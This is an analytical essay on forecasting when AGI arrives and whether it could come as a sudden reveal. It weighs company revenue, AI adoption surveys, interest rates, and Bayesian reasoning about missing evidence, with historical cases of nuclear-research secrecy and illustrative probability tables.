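The AI Futures Project uses revenue as one anchor for its forecasts, with revenue growing about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index's trend is about 15 points a year, so revenue would grow roughly tenfold each year and double every 4.5 points, or a little under four months.

At its usual rate, the index should have risen by about 11 points in the first nine months of 2026, which under this rule implies 5.6-fold revenue growth. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew fourfold, with Anthropic's growing nearly eightfold and OpenAI's 2.3-fold. The rule is therefore usable for the two companies together but badly wrong for OpenAI. A forecaster who applied it to a single company would mostly be measuring changes in market share.

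To get from revenue to D, a forecaster must also guess how much revenue would correspond to AGI. The two companies' newest figures total $131 billion. If AGI corresponds to $1 trillion a year for the two combined, the rule puts it 13 points away, or about 11 months if the trend continues. If AGI corresponds to $10 trillion, which is 8% of the $118 trillion world economy, it is 28 points away, or 23 months.

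The choice between those targets changes D by a year, but the $20 billion mistake about OpenAI would have changed it by less than a month, so better accounts would do little to improve the estimate. Competition is another problem, because several companies selling equally good systems could drive prices so low that AGI earned much less than the wages of the people whose work it did.

The anchor is more useful for testing a forecast than for making one. Someone who thinks today's products are five years from AGI on the current trend has to explain why customers already quadruple their spending in nine months. Those customers may be buying help with programming, where AI is strongest, and will stop when they have enough. A forecaster who gives this explanation should expect spending growth to fall sharply before AI spreads to other office work.

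### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau's survey is the most regular record of AI adoption. The bureau sends it to 200,000 businesses every two weeks, out of a panel of 1.2 million, so each business answers once every 12 weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), a chart of the bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share of businesses using AI rising from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the survey that ended on 4 October 2026. Willison's chart, which averages six surveys at a time, puts the share at 40.7% for firms with at least 250 staff and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49.

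Measured adoption depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services. In September 2025, 7% to 13% said yes, depending on firm size. The bureau then asked about AI in any business function, and the share saying yes rose. A forecaster who joined the two series would see a jump in adoption that never happened. The old series had also misled people in the other direction. In September 2025 a chart by the investment firm Apollo appeared to show large companies giving up on AI, but their use has risen steadily under the new question.

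Other surveys produce much higher numbers. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026) and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. In a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small businesses, 86% did (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). The owners had all taken part in a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they are probably keener on new tools than most.

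Survey estimates of AI adoption range from a quarter to nearly nine-tenths, so the level of adoption is almost useless for judging how close products are to AGI. Changes within one survey are more reliable, and depth of use is more relevant. Only 15% of the firms in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated AI into their core operations. But among AI users in that survey, the share who used it for financial analysis and planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026. Such tasks are closer to the work AGI would have to do than writing advertisements is.

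Revenue and adoption can grow at very different rates because a survey counts each firm once, however much it spends. From November 2025 to early October 2026, the Census adoption rate rose by about two-fifths of its starting level, while the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic quadrupled in less time. This suggests that the extra money came largely from customers who already used AI and began to use far more of it. NDTV Profit reports that about 250 of Anthropic's customers each brought in at least $10 million in a year. If one of them doubles its spending, Anthropic's revenue rises by millions but the adoption rate stays the same.

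Adoption can also rise while revenue barely moves, for example if a million small firms start using a free chatbot. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives who could use AI to run their firms used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Usage among the heaviest users is a better guide than the average to whether products are approaching AGI.

### Where the gains disappear

A large improvement in one task can lead to only a small improvement for customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

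The first two numbers are consistent if writing code is only part of the work. A 180% increase means programmers do 2.8 times as much coding in the same time. If coding took about 36% of the effort of releasing a program, and the rest (testing, design and approval) took as long as before, releases would rise by 30%. The lack of additional downloads suggests another limit, since people have only so much use for new programs.

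Anthropic shows a similar pattern inside one firm. According to Mint's summary of its prospectus, the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Revenue per employee over the past 12 months was $6.6 million, 4.7 times the $1.4 million of a year earlier. METR estimated that the company's research pace had only about doubled. These figures cover different periods, and revenue depends on demand as well as productivity, but they are still a good reason to discount any claim about AI based on lines of code.

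Most firms see much less than that. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported no effect from AI on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Over the next three years, they expected productivity to rise by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and employment to fall by 0.7%. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of owners who used AI said it hadn't changed the size of their workforce, while 6% had cut staff and 5% had added staff.

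The effects these executives forecast are tiny compared with what AGI would bring. If today's products were one year from doing nearly all computer work, most of the executives would be badly wrong about the next three years. They could well be, because they are experts on their own firms and not on the rate of AI progress. Their reports about the past three years deserve more weight than their predictions, but those reports mostly concern older models.

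### Slow diffusion and late statistics

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects will be gradual even if its capabilities advance suddenly, because people and institutions take time to adopt it. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares three earlier inventions. The light bulb raised productivity as firms installed it, and then the gains stopped. The electric dynamo kept raising productivity for much longer, as owners rebuilt their factories around it. The microscope helped researchers make further discoveries.

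Baily and colleagues find that generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, so its eventual effects could be large and lasting. They also warn that economies have historically been slow to absorb such technologies. In one trial they cite, call-centre staff became 14% more productive with AI, but in a McKinsey survey 80% of firms using generative AI reported no tangible effect on their overall earnings.

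The argument is convincing for systems that people have to install, but less so for AGI, which could do much of the integration work itself, such as connecting databases, writing procedures and training staff. Electric motors in 1900 couldn't redesign the factories that used them. AGI would still need permission to see confidential records, though, and somebody would have to accept legal responsibility for the accounts.

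If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, weak economic effects are poor evidence that AGI is far away, because the effects would stay weak for some time even after a laboratory revealed it. Their view therefore fits a sudden reveal as easily as a gradual arrival.

In "Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds" (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo makes a more worrying argument about the same delay. He argues that the most important point is when people can no longer change how things turn out, and that it could come before world output accelerates. If it did, output statistics, including the doublings in Christiano's test, would show AI's effects too late to warn anyone.

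GDP mostly misses research inside AI companies because statisticians usually value in-house research at its cost. If a laboratory's AI did a year of research in a month, GDP would include the month's electricity, chips and salaries but not the eleven months saved. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to do this kind of research, using AI to improve AI, and reports the company's claim that its business will otherwise lose to its rivals.

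The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, can use revenue as an anchor without contradicting his earlier objection to GDP. AI companies can see a change in sales within weeks, while national accounts take months and then need revision. But the objection also applies to revenue when a laboratory uses its best model only for research, because the model earns nothing until the company sells it or something made with it.

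### What interest rates should do if AGI is near

Bond prices can avoid the delay because investors act on what they expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would be high if markets expected transformative AI soon. By "transformative" they mean AI that either speeds up economic growth enormously or kills everyone.

The argument starts from why people save. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to go without things now, and may want to borrow. Someone who expects to be dead in ten years has even less reason to save. In both cases fewer people want to lend, so borrowers must offer them more. A standard approximation puts this on one line:

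**real interest rate ≈ impatience + (dislike of uneven spending × growth) + yearly chance of extinction**

For example, if impatience is 1% a year, the dislike of uneven spending is set at 1, and people expect 2% growth and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. It would be 11% if everybody expected 10% growth instead, and 8% if they expected 2% growth but a 5% yearly chance of extinction.

In their original post, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely within those decades or markets are badly wrong about it. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish added evidence for the mechanism. They calculated real rates using surveys of expected inflation in many countries, and found that long-term real rates were higher where people expected faster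 growth.

The argument from interest rates is much stronger against certainty that AGI is near than against a moderate probability. At a real rate of 3%, a promise to pay $100 in 30 years is worth $41 today. Suppose transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving well before then and making the payment worthless to its owner, who will be either dead or so rich that $100 no longer matters. The promise loses 10% of its value, which raises the yearly rate only to about 3.4%. A 50% chance would raise it to 5.4%. Rates can easily move by 0.4 percentage points for other reasons, so they would look almost the same whether investors gave AGI a 10% chance or ignored it.

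Interest rates on shorter loans are more sensitive to near-term AGI. On a ten-year loan, the same 50% chance would raise the rate from 3% to more than 10%, because the whole loss of value is spread over only ten years. For forecasters who expect AGI by 2028, ten-year real rates are more useful to watch than 30-year ones.

### Objections, and where rates stand

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can mean either more of the goods people already have or goods far better than any available now. If people expect AI to offer a cure for ageing soon, a dollar could be worth more to them in ten years than today. They would then save more, so expecting AGI could lower interest rates.

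The extinction half of the argument also assumes that people who expect to die will spend their savings, but many wouldn't. A person who borrows heavily and then survives is ruined, so it can make sense to plan for survival even if it is unlikely. Few people who worry about AI have run up large debts.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) predicts even higher rates. It assumes that AI will take over work people now do for wages, and that the income from that work will go to households in proportion to their wealth when AI arrives. Households therefore compete to build up wealth beforehand. In the baseline scenarios, this competition raises one-year real rates to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without it. Actual rates are far lower, so either few people expect AI to distribute income this way soon, or those who do aren't acting on it.

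Long-term US yields fell on average around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. Under the simple theory, releases that brought AGI closer should have raised them. Investors may have learned that extreme outcomes were less likely than they had feared, or Marginal Revolution's objection may be right.

*Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that bond yields and borrowing costs were rising by late October 2026. Chow and colleagues predict a move in this direction, but AI companies were also borrowing and raising money on an enormous scale. NDTV Profit puts Anthropic's spending commitments alone at $900.9 billion. When companies compete for money to build data centres, rates can rise even if savers don't expect AGI. Inflation and government borrowing also raise yields, so the rise is weak evidence that investors' expectations about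 AGI have changed.

Company valuations also vary too much to distinguish a company that will build AGI in two years from one that will merely sell a lot of software. In October, some investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after the company disclosed some financial details. Business Today reports that one research firm thought the company was worth $150 billion.

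Investors can price in what they know or suspect, but not a capability that a laboratory has kept secret, so all market evidence is especially limited for forecasting a sudden reveal. Low interest rates are some evidence that investors don't widely expect AGI soon, but they don't show that commercial products will lead up to it. Rates would probably also be low just before a laboratory revealed AGI without warning.

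### Signs that would come before AGI, and signs that would not

If AGI arrives gradually, the earliest useful sign would be customers handing over whole jobs to AI as well as tasks. The heaviest users would start paying for finished accounts or completed legal work, with fewer people checking each step. AI companies' revenue from those customers would keep rising even as prices fell. The share of small firms in the Goldman Sachs survey that have fully integrated AI, now 15%, should also rise, although large software-based firms would probably move first. Before a sudden reveal, these signs would be weak or confined to programming.

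Productivity, GDP and employment would mostly trail AGI, whichever way it arrived. So would adoption by small firms that buy new software only when their old contract ends. A large fall in office employment would be strong evidence that products had become very capable, but it would be normal not to see one in the year before AGI.

User numbers, share prices and spending on data centres could look much the same whether AGI arrives suddenly or through visible commercial steps. OpenAI has committed to buying about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Those contracts would be equally large whether it used the chips to serve customers or to run research with a model it never sells.

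How a company divides its computing between customers and research is more informative. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's operating expenses rose about 65%, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion, while its revenue rose 47%. Anthropic attributed the increase in expenses to expensive short-term computing contracts and $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations, although a laboratory reserving more chips for secret research might report similar figures. If research costs grew much faster than sales for several quarters, with no such explanation and no stronger products, outsiders would have better reason to suspect a widening gap.

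## How to weigh missing evidence and reach a forecast

A missing sign counts against a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis made the sign likely, so a forecaster has to ask how likely each possible future was to produce it. For example, few firms hand whole office jobs to AI. This would be equally normal if AGI were 20 years away or if a laboratory were about to reveal it without warning.

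### Bayes' rule for a sign that never appeared

Bayes' rule turns this principle into arithmetic. The odds between two hypotheses after an observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. For hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and an observation E, the rule is:

**P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = P(H₁) / P(H₂) × P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)**

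P(H₁ | E) is the probability of H₁ given the observation E, which can be an absence, such as "nobody has seen a product that does whole office jobs".

The philosopher Elliott Sober, who wrote about absent evidence in 2009, also measures the strength of evidence by the likelihood ratio. His main example is fossils. If two species share an ancestor, intermediate animals must once have lived, but very few animals leave a fossil that anyone finds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of finding an intermediate fossil is 1% if the species share an ancestor and 0.5% if they don't. Finding one then favours a shared ancestor by two to one. The chance of finding none is 99% if they share an ancestor and 99.5% if they don't, so a failed search is almost no evidence.

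Missing evidence counts against a claim to the extent that we would expect to find evidence if the claim were true. A quick look is enough to rule out an elephant in a garage, but a missing fossil is only weak evidence that a species never existed, because we wouldn't expect to find many fossils anyway. For AI, how much we can infer from missing evidence depends on how closely outsiders can look.

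Sober also gives the example of a fishing net with holes so wide that it catches only large fish. A catch from this net is no evidence that the lake has no small ones. Public tests of AI have a similar limitation, because they mostly cover models that outsiders can use.

### A worked case with three outcomes

To use illustrative numbers, a forecaster starts with a 5% chance that AGI arrives suddenly within three years, a 25% chance that it arrives gradually in that time, and a 70% chance that it doesn't arrive in that time. The forecaster then looks for a clear precursor, meaning a product that many firms hand whole office jobs to, and finds none.

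| Outcome | Before | Chance of seeing no clear precursor | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden, within three years | 5% | 0.90 | 0.045 | 5.6% |
| Gradual, within three years | 25% | 0.40 | 0.100 | 12.3% |
| Not within three years | 70% | 0.95 | 0.665 | 82.1% |

The products add up to 0.81, and dividing each one by 0.81 gives the last column.

Seeing no clear precursor lowers the chance of AGI within three years from 30% to 18%, because most of the 30% was for a gradual arrival, which would probably have produced a precursor by now. But if AGI does arrive within three years, the chance that it arrives suddenly rises from 17% to 31%. The absence of a clear precursor is 2.25 times as likely before a sudden reveal as during a gradual arrival, so the odds of sudden to gradual arrival go from 1:5 to 2.25:5.

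The missing products therefore make AGI less likely to arrive soon, but more likely to be a surprise if it does. Both conclusions can be right, even though they sound opposed. The missing products are barely evidence for a sudden reveal, since they raise its probability by only about half a percentage point.

Finding a clear precursor would have made a sudden arrival less likely. The chance of finding one is 0.10 if AGI arrives suddenly, 0.60 if it arrives gradually and 0.05 if neither happens, which would give 2.6% for a sudden arrival, 78.9% for a gradual one and 18.4% for neither. A forecaster who raises the probability of a sudden arrival when products are missing also has to lower it when strong products appear.

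### Describing what was seen

"No clear precursor" covers both a world with no useful AI and a world where AI writes most of a company's code but can't yet be trusted with its accounts. The next table separates these very different observations, again with illustrative numbers. In each column, the chances in the first two rows add up to the figure used above (0.90, 0.40 or 0.95).

| Observation | Chance if sudden / gradual / neither | Result: sudden | Gradual | Neither |
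|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardly any useful products | 0.40 / 0.05 / 0.60 | 4.4% | 2.8% | 92.8% |
| Strong products in a few fields | 0.50 / 0.35 / 0.35 | 7.0% | 24.5% | 68.5% |
| Clear precursor | 0.10 / 0.60 / 0.05 | 2.6% | 78.9% | 18.4% |

The middle row is closest to what outsiders can see in December 2026, because AI products are strong mainly in programming. With this description, the chance of AGI within three years is 31%, almost the same as before. The chance fell to 18% because today's products were treated as if they might not exist.

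The starting probabilities must also predate the observation. Someone who settled on 30% after seeing the products of 2026 has already used them as evidence, and updating on them again would count them twice.

### Whether a laboratory already has it

The same method applies to the suspicion that some laboratory already has AGI and hasn't told anyone. If a laboratory did have it, outsiders might hear nothing for either of two reasons:

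**chance of silence = withheld × not leaked + released × not noticed**

"Withheld" is the probability that the laboratory keeps the system from outsiders, and "released" is one minus that. Suppose a withheld system has a 60% chance of leaking and outsiders have a 95% chance of noticing a released one. If laboratories withhold such a system 10% of the time, the chance of silence is 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.085. If they withhold it half the time, it is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.225.

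Suppose also that silence is certain if nobody has AGI. Silence then favours "nobody has it" by about 12:1 in the first case and 4:1 in the second. A forecaster who began with a 5% probability of a hidden AGI would end at 0.4% in the first case and 1.2% in the second. Silence is therefore much weaker evidence against a hidden AGI when withholding is common.

The 60% chance of a leak depends on how many people know. If 1,000 employees each independently have a 0.1% chance of talking, the chance that at least one talks is 63%. If only 100 employees know, it is less than 10%. A laboratory that wanted to keep AGI secret would presumably limit access, so a leak is probably less likely than the usual rate of leaks about new models suggests.

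The insiders who spoke to Axios in November said that the unreleased models did not yet far surpass people in virtually every field. Sources willing to discuss those models would probably have mentioned AGI too, so their account is better evidence against a hidden AGI than silence would be, though that is a higher standard than AGI as defined here.

A leak also achieves little unless somebody believes it. In July 1941 a British committee concluded in the MAUD report that a bomb was possible with about 25 pounds of enriched uranium. The historian David Holloway says in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that a Soviet agent got the report to Moscow by October. Nothing happened, because the German army was advancing on the city and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that such good information was a trap.

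If outsiders dismiss half of all true leaks, a 60% chance of a leak becomes a 30% chance of a leak they believe. If there is also a 50% chance that a developer with AGI would withhold it, silence is less than three times as likely when nobody has AGI as when somebody does.

### Many missing signs, one cause

Forecasters may count the absence of a strong product, a record test score, a technical paper and a rise in revenue as four reasons to doubt that AGI exists. Suppose each sign has a 40% chance of being absent even if a laboratory has AGI. If the four were independent, the chance of all being absent would be 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%, and their absence would give a likelihood ratio of about 39:1 against AGI.

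But a single decision to keep the model internal would remove all four signs. Suppose the laboratory makes that decision 30% of the time, and otherwise each sign has a one-in-seven chance of being absent. Each sign is still absent 40% of the time overall, but the chance of missing all four is just over 30%, so the evidence falls from 39:1 to a little over 3:1. The second, third and fourth missing signs add little to the first.

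Physicists attempted this kind of shared silence at the start of the nuclear age. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) describes how the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried in early 1939 to stop colleagues outside the dictatorships from publishing work on chain reactions in uranium. British and American scientists were willing, but the attempt collapsed when the leading French group published anyway.

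Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, succeeded a year later. He got himself put in charge of a small committee and wrote to journal editors, asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks the committee controlled everything American physicists published on the subject, without government involvement. Weart places Breit's proposal around the beginning of June 1940, while Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account, places it at a meeting in April.

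The same committee was holding back papers from different journals, so the gaps in each journal were not independent evidence. Two of the missing results were important. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists later measured this wrongly, gave up on carbon and never got enough of the alternative. Louis Turner at Princeton had worked out how a reactor could make the element later named plutonium, the easiest route to a bomb. A foreign reader who took the lack of such papers as a lack of progress would have been badly mistaken.

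### When the silence itself is a sign

One foreign reader, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, drew a better conclusion. In 1940 he had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. He later looked through the journals and found that American papers on nuclear physics had stopped appearing. He concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to start one too. The physicist Rudolf Peierls tells the story in a 1995 review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* for The New York Review of Books.

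Flyorov could learn something from the silence because American physicists had been publishing eagerly on fission, and they were unlikely to have all lost interest in such an exciting discovery. Suppose he thought there was an 80% chance of such a silence if the Americans had a secret project, and a 20% chance if they didn't, because the war had given physicists other work. The likelihood ratio would be 4:1. If he had started with even odds that there was a secret project, he would now put the probability at 80%.

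The United States had also not responded to Flyorov's own discovery, and a Soviet account quoted by the bookseller Ptak lists this among the things that convinced the Soviets. But Ptak points out a serious alternative explanation, that Americans had reason to ignore a Soviet paper because Stalin had signed a pact with Hitler in 1939.

Flyorov's method would have misled someone who applied it to the Soviet Union. Soviet fission research largely stopped in June 1941, when Germany invaded and the physicists turned to other war work. According to Holloway, one paper that went unpublished for this reason included a calculation that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of uranium. An American who noticed the lack of Soviet papers in early 1942 might have inferred a secret bomb project, but Stalin did not order one until that September.

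Flyorov was right about the Americans, but his letter probably mattered less than its fame suggests. Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) says that Stalin promptly set up a bomb programme in response. But Peierls doubts that the letter would have made a difference by itself, because spies had already delivered the MAUD report. Holloway adds that Stalin signed the order five months after the letter, and that separate intelligence about German work had reached him by then.

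To apply his method to AI, a forecaster needs something that a company does regularly and might stop doing. Most leading laboratories already keep their best methods secret, so the absence of a paper on a new training technique is not surprising. A forecaster would learn more if a company stopped publishing a quarterly measure of its models' progress, or if one that had released a flagship model every two months went half a year without a release, though trouble with a training run could also explain that delay.

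### The argument that there will be no alarm

Yudkowsky argues that people cannot wait for a clear sign that AGI is close. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he begins with a 1968 experiment in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false, but Yudkowsky thinks people respond to an alarm because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

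He argues that AGI will have smoke but no alarm. There may be signs, but people will dispute each of them until AGI actually exists. He gives several reasons:

- Even the people who build a technology may not see it coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, two years before he flew. Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one.
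- The best-informed project sets the date, while most experts judge by what they know themselves.
- Researchers judge the remaining work by how hard it is with today's tools. In 2017 a student could do in a week roughly what had taken the whole field's effort five years earlier.
- Successes are ambiguous. When a computer won at chess, people learned partly that AI had advanced and partly that chess was easier than they had thought.

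Yudkowsky also doubted that experts who called AGI distant had any model behind their forecasts. He once asked a panel of well-known researchers for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two hesitant answers. One was a score of at least 80% on a language test on which the best result was then between 50% and 60%. A few months later, a program reached about 70%.

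Yudkowsky's examples of surprised inventors are weak evidence about how often experts are surprised, because he chose them for being surprised. Weart's history also includes Szilard, who foresaw a nuclear chain reaction and had been working on the idea since 1933. When he raised the need for secrecy in 1939, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down the possibility and to Szilard meant assuming the worst. Fermi was more eminent, so an outsider would have had little reason to believe Szilard. This fits Yudkowsky's view that even if somebody can time a breakthrough, nobody else will know whom to listen to.

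The Soviet project supports him more strongly. By early summer 1945, Soviet leaders had years of detailed intelligence on the American bomb. Yet in May, according to Holloway, the heads of their own project asked for only about 400 more people. Stalin ordered a crash programme only after Hiroshima, and by 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people.

The essay's claim that forecasts have no model behind them is now out of date. Forecasters publish dated predictions with probabilities, and others grade them. Yudkowsky's survey evidence was also weaker than he suggested. One group of researchers gave a median of 121 years for machines to take over all occupations, while another gave 44 years for machines to do every task better and more cheaply. He took the gap as a sign that they were making numbers up. A commenter on the essay pointed out that the first group had just estimated dates for a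 series of increasingly difficult jobs, which may have pushed their last answer later.

Yudkowsky imagined that, near the end, prominent heads of AI research would still be mocking people who worried, and that sceptics would still point to AI's inability to hold a sensible conversation. Both details now look wrong. In 2026 the heads of leading laboratories talk openly about AGI being close. He called the scenario implausibly specific when he wrote it, so its failure counts little against him.

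His central prediction has held up much better. OpenAI's talk of "the AGI era" didn't produce agreement that AGI has arrived, so signs that it is merely close probably won't produce agreement either.

If the essay is right that no agreed sign will appear before AGI, however near it is, then the lack of one is no evidence that AGI is far away. In the first worked example, the chance of seeing no clear sign during a gradual arrival would then rise from 0.40 to about 0.95. The results become 4.7%, 25.1% and 70.2%, almost the same as the starting probabilities.

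A forecaster can still update on early signs of AGI, such as a test score or a firm handing its accounts to AI, without anyone else's agreement. A reader who expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did replied that absence of evidence is still weak evidence. She was right about any sign that has a reasonable chance of appearing before AGI does.

Another commenter compared AGI to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls at the start and still 20 rolls just before the 1 appears, even if the forecaster has made no mistake. This model works well if AGI depends on a single insight that could come at any time, but poorly if it depends on many small improvements, because those add up and outsiders can measure some of them. AI progress probably involves some of both, which is why the distance D from today's products to AGI is much harder to estimate than next year's test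 scores.

Yudkowsky also put a significant probability on there being "not much sign visible outside a Manhattan Project until Hiroshima", because the scenario is simple. It is simple to describe, but it requires a laboratory to get far ahead, keep its staff quiet and have no competitor selling something nearly as good. Even the Manhattan Project had visible beginnings. In February 1939 an American news service reported that exploding uranium atoms might set each other off, though years of silence followed.

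### Putting the estimates into the gap formula

In the gap formula, the gap at reveal is the capability jump plus the release lag times the internal pace. With a jump equal to 2 months of trend, a lag of 3.5 months and a pace of 1, the gap is 5.5 months, or about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which would look like a good product launch. With the same jump, a lag of 12 months and a pace of 3, the gap is 38 months, or about 48 points, which is twice the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

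Raising only the lag from 3.5 to 12 months adds 8.5 months to the gap, and raising only the pace from 1 to 3 adds 7 months. Raising both adds 32.5 months, more than twice the sum of the separate increases, because the faster pace then applies to the longer lag.

For a laboratory with a 2-month jump, a 4-month lag and a pace of 1.7, the gap is about 9 months. Near these values, the lag is the most important input. Varying it from 2 to 9 months moves the gap from 5 to 17 months, while varying the pace from 1.3 to 2.5 moves the gap only from 7 to 12 months. With a 12-month lag, the same range of paces would move the gap from 18 to 32 months. A forecaster with limited time should therefore study release policy first, and give research speed more attention when the lag is long.

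A forecaster can list separate cases and give each a probability instead of averaging the inputs. The probabilities below are illustrative and assume that AGI arrives within three years.

| Case | Jump | Lag | Pace | Gap in months of trend | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary release | 2 | 3.5 | 1 | 5.5 | 30% |
| Faster research, ordinary wait | 2 | 4 | 1.7 | 8.8 | 32% |
| Long delay | 2 | 9 | 1.7 | 17.3 | 18% |
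| Long delay and feedback loop | 2 | 12 | 3 | 38 | 12% |
| New method | 20 | 4 | 1.7 | 26.8 | 8% |

The average gap is 14 months, which is not close to the gap in any of the five cases. The probability of a sudden reveal is 20% if a gap of at least 18 months counts as sudden, and 38% if the threshold is 12 months.

If competitors' products keep improving at the usual public rate, these gaps would shrink by up to a month for every month of waiting. The long delay would then leave a gap of only about 8 months, but the gaps in the last two cases would still exceed 18 months. With this competition included, the sudden share is 20% under either threshold.

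The 12% for a long delay combined with a feedback loop needs the most care. It is the 30% probability of a long delay multiplied by an assumed 40% chance that a long delay comes with the faster pace, near 3. The two are likely to occur together because a laboratory whose models are speeding up its research has more reason to keep its chips for that research, hide its methods and worry about safety. If a pace near 3 had a 15% chance regardless of the delay, the combined probability would be less than 5%.

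A forecaster's view of D limits these probabilities. For example, a forecaster might think public products are 60 months of trend progress from AGI. If those products stay on trend, they will cover 36 of those months in three years, so AGI can arrive by then only if the gap at reveal is at least 24 months. That rules out the first three cases, so this forecaster would assign nearly all their probability of AGI within three years to a sudden reveal.

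### From cases to a forecast

Suppose a forecaster again starts with a 30% chance of AGI within three years and uses the table's 20% share for sudden arrival. The starting probabilities are 6% for a sudden arrival, 24% for a gradual one and 70% for no AGI in that period. Updating on strong products in a few fields, with the illustrative chances given earlier, changes these to about 8%, 23% and 68%.

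The forecast depends heavily on the first input, the chance of AGI within three years, which the gap formula doesn't supply. A forecaster who started at 60% and agreed with everything else would end with about 16% for a sudden arrival and 46% for a gradual one. Much of the disagreement about a sudden reveal may therefore be about whether AGI is close.

The probabilities assigned to long delays already reflect news about withheld models, so a separate update for that news would count it twice. The same applies to reports of faster research, which are already included in the estimate of pace.

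### What should change the forecast

One commenter on the fire-alarm essay suggested asking AI researchers what their personal alarm would be and what they were sure AI could not do within a given number of years. Another asked how much warning each alarm would give. A forecaster can similarly write down in advance which observations would change which estimates. Without that record, the forecaster could easily explain away a surprising product or treat every delay as evidence of a secret project.

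These revisions start from the 8%, 23% and 68% forecast and the inputs behind it, and they are also illustrative.

| Observation | What to change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Many firms hand whole office jobs to products on sale | Replace "strong products in a few fields" with "clear precursor" | 3% sudden, 78% gradual, 19% neither |
| A leading company decides to keep its best models internal | Raise the long delay with a feedback loop from 12% to 24% | Sudden share before the update rises from 20% to 31% |
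| Outside assessors find a pace of 2.5 at a second laboratory | Raise the pace from 1.7 | Adds about 3 months to the gap after a four-month wait |
| Independent testers score an unreleased model 25 points above the best public one | Replace the estimated gap with the measured one | A gap of 20 months |
| A competitor sells a model as good as the withheld one | Remove the lead | The gap closes, whatever the first laboratory does |

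A direct measurement deserves more weight than the formula, which is needed only because outsiders usually lack such measurements. Vague rumours deserve very little weight. If talk of a secret breakthrough circulates in 80% of quarters without one and 95% of quarters with one, hearing it multiplies the odds of a breakthrough by only about 1.2.

A forecast also needs a fixed end date before anyone can grade it. Suppose the chance of AGI arriving is the same every year and adds up to 30% over three years. If the first year passes without it, the chance that it arrives by the original date falls to 21%, while the chance for the next three years is still 30%. A forecaster who always says "30% within three years" may therefore be consistent, even though the end date keeps moving.
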